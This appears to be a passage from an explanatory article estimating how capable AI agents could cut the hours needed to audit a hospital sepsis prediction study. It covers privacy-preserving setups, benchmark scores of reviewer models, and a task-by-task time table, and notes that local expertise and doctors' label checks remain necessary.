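Patient records need stricter protection than manuscripts. A reviewer with permission to see the sepsis team's records usually has no right to pass them to a technology company. One solution is to let the agent write its checks using dummy data and have the hospital run them on the real records, as OpenSAFELY does for researchers. Another is for the hospital to download an LLM and run it on site, though the choice of LLM matters. Two small downloadable reviewers in Zubeldia and colleagues' study found fewer than 3% of the errors. But on a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their scientists' ratings, the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored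 48.5%, between GPT-5.4 (41.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (50.5%).

### What would change for the sepsis audit?

The full audit would take a person about 95 hours. The table below estimates how many hours of people's time it would take with a capable agent, assuming the hospital lets the agent work on the hospital's computers. Like the original budget, these figures are guesses.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | What a person still does |
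|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access to the records | 8 | 8 | Completes the course, the agreement and the forms |
| Rebuilding the software environment | 6 | 1 | Reads the list of changes |
| Reading the code | 20 | 4 | Checks the passages that the agent lists |
| Rebuilding the patient cohort | 30 | 12 | Decides when each case of sepsis began |
| Retraining the model | 6 | 1 | Compares the results |
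| Testing for leakage | 14 | 4 | Judges which predictors depend on a doctor's suspicion |
| Checking the labels | 5 | 5 | Reads the notes of 20 admissions |
| Writing the report | 6 | 3 | Questions the authors and edits the draft |
| Total | 95 | 38 | |

AI tools make the programming much less work, but the auditor still needs access to the records and knowledge of how the hospital keeps them. For example, if the database lists blood results under the time the sample was taken, an agent might report no leakage, while someone who works at the hospital would know that doctors saw some of those results hours later.

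AI could make the label check more thorough rather than faster. An LLM running inside the hospital could read the notes of all 2,000 patients labelled with sepsis. The doctor could then spend her five hours on the cases where the LLM's answer differed from the label, plus a random sample of the others.

At 38 hours per paper, a journal could audit all 200 of its prediction studies in 7,600 hours a year, down from 19,000. But AI also helps authors write more papers. The AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the surge coincided with rapid advances in LLMs, though the field was also growing for other reasons. Medical journals are also receiving more papers, including many formulaic analyses of public datasets that may be AI-assisted.

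If the number of prediction studies at the journal also doubled, auditing them all would take 15,200 hours, only a fifth less than before AI. Getting access and reading patients' notes would take 5,200 hours instead of 2,600, and the doctors who read the notes are already in short supply.

Authors could do much of this work before they submit. The sepsis team already has access to the records and knows how its hospital keeps them. Kim and colleagues have released an open-source AI reviewer that comments on manuscripts before submission, and a journal could add a list of checks for an agent to run on the data. An honest team that had split its data by admission would then discover the mistake while it could still rerun the study, though a dishonest team could fake the results.
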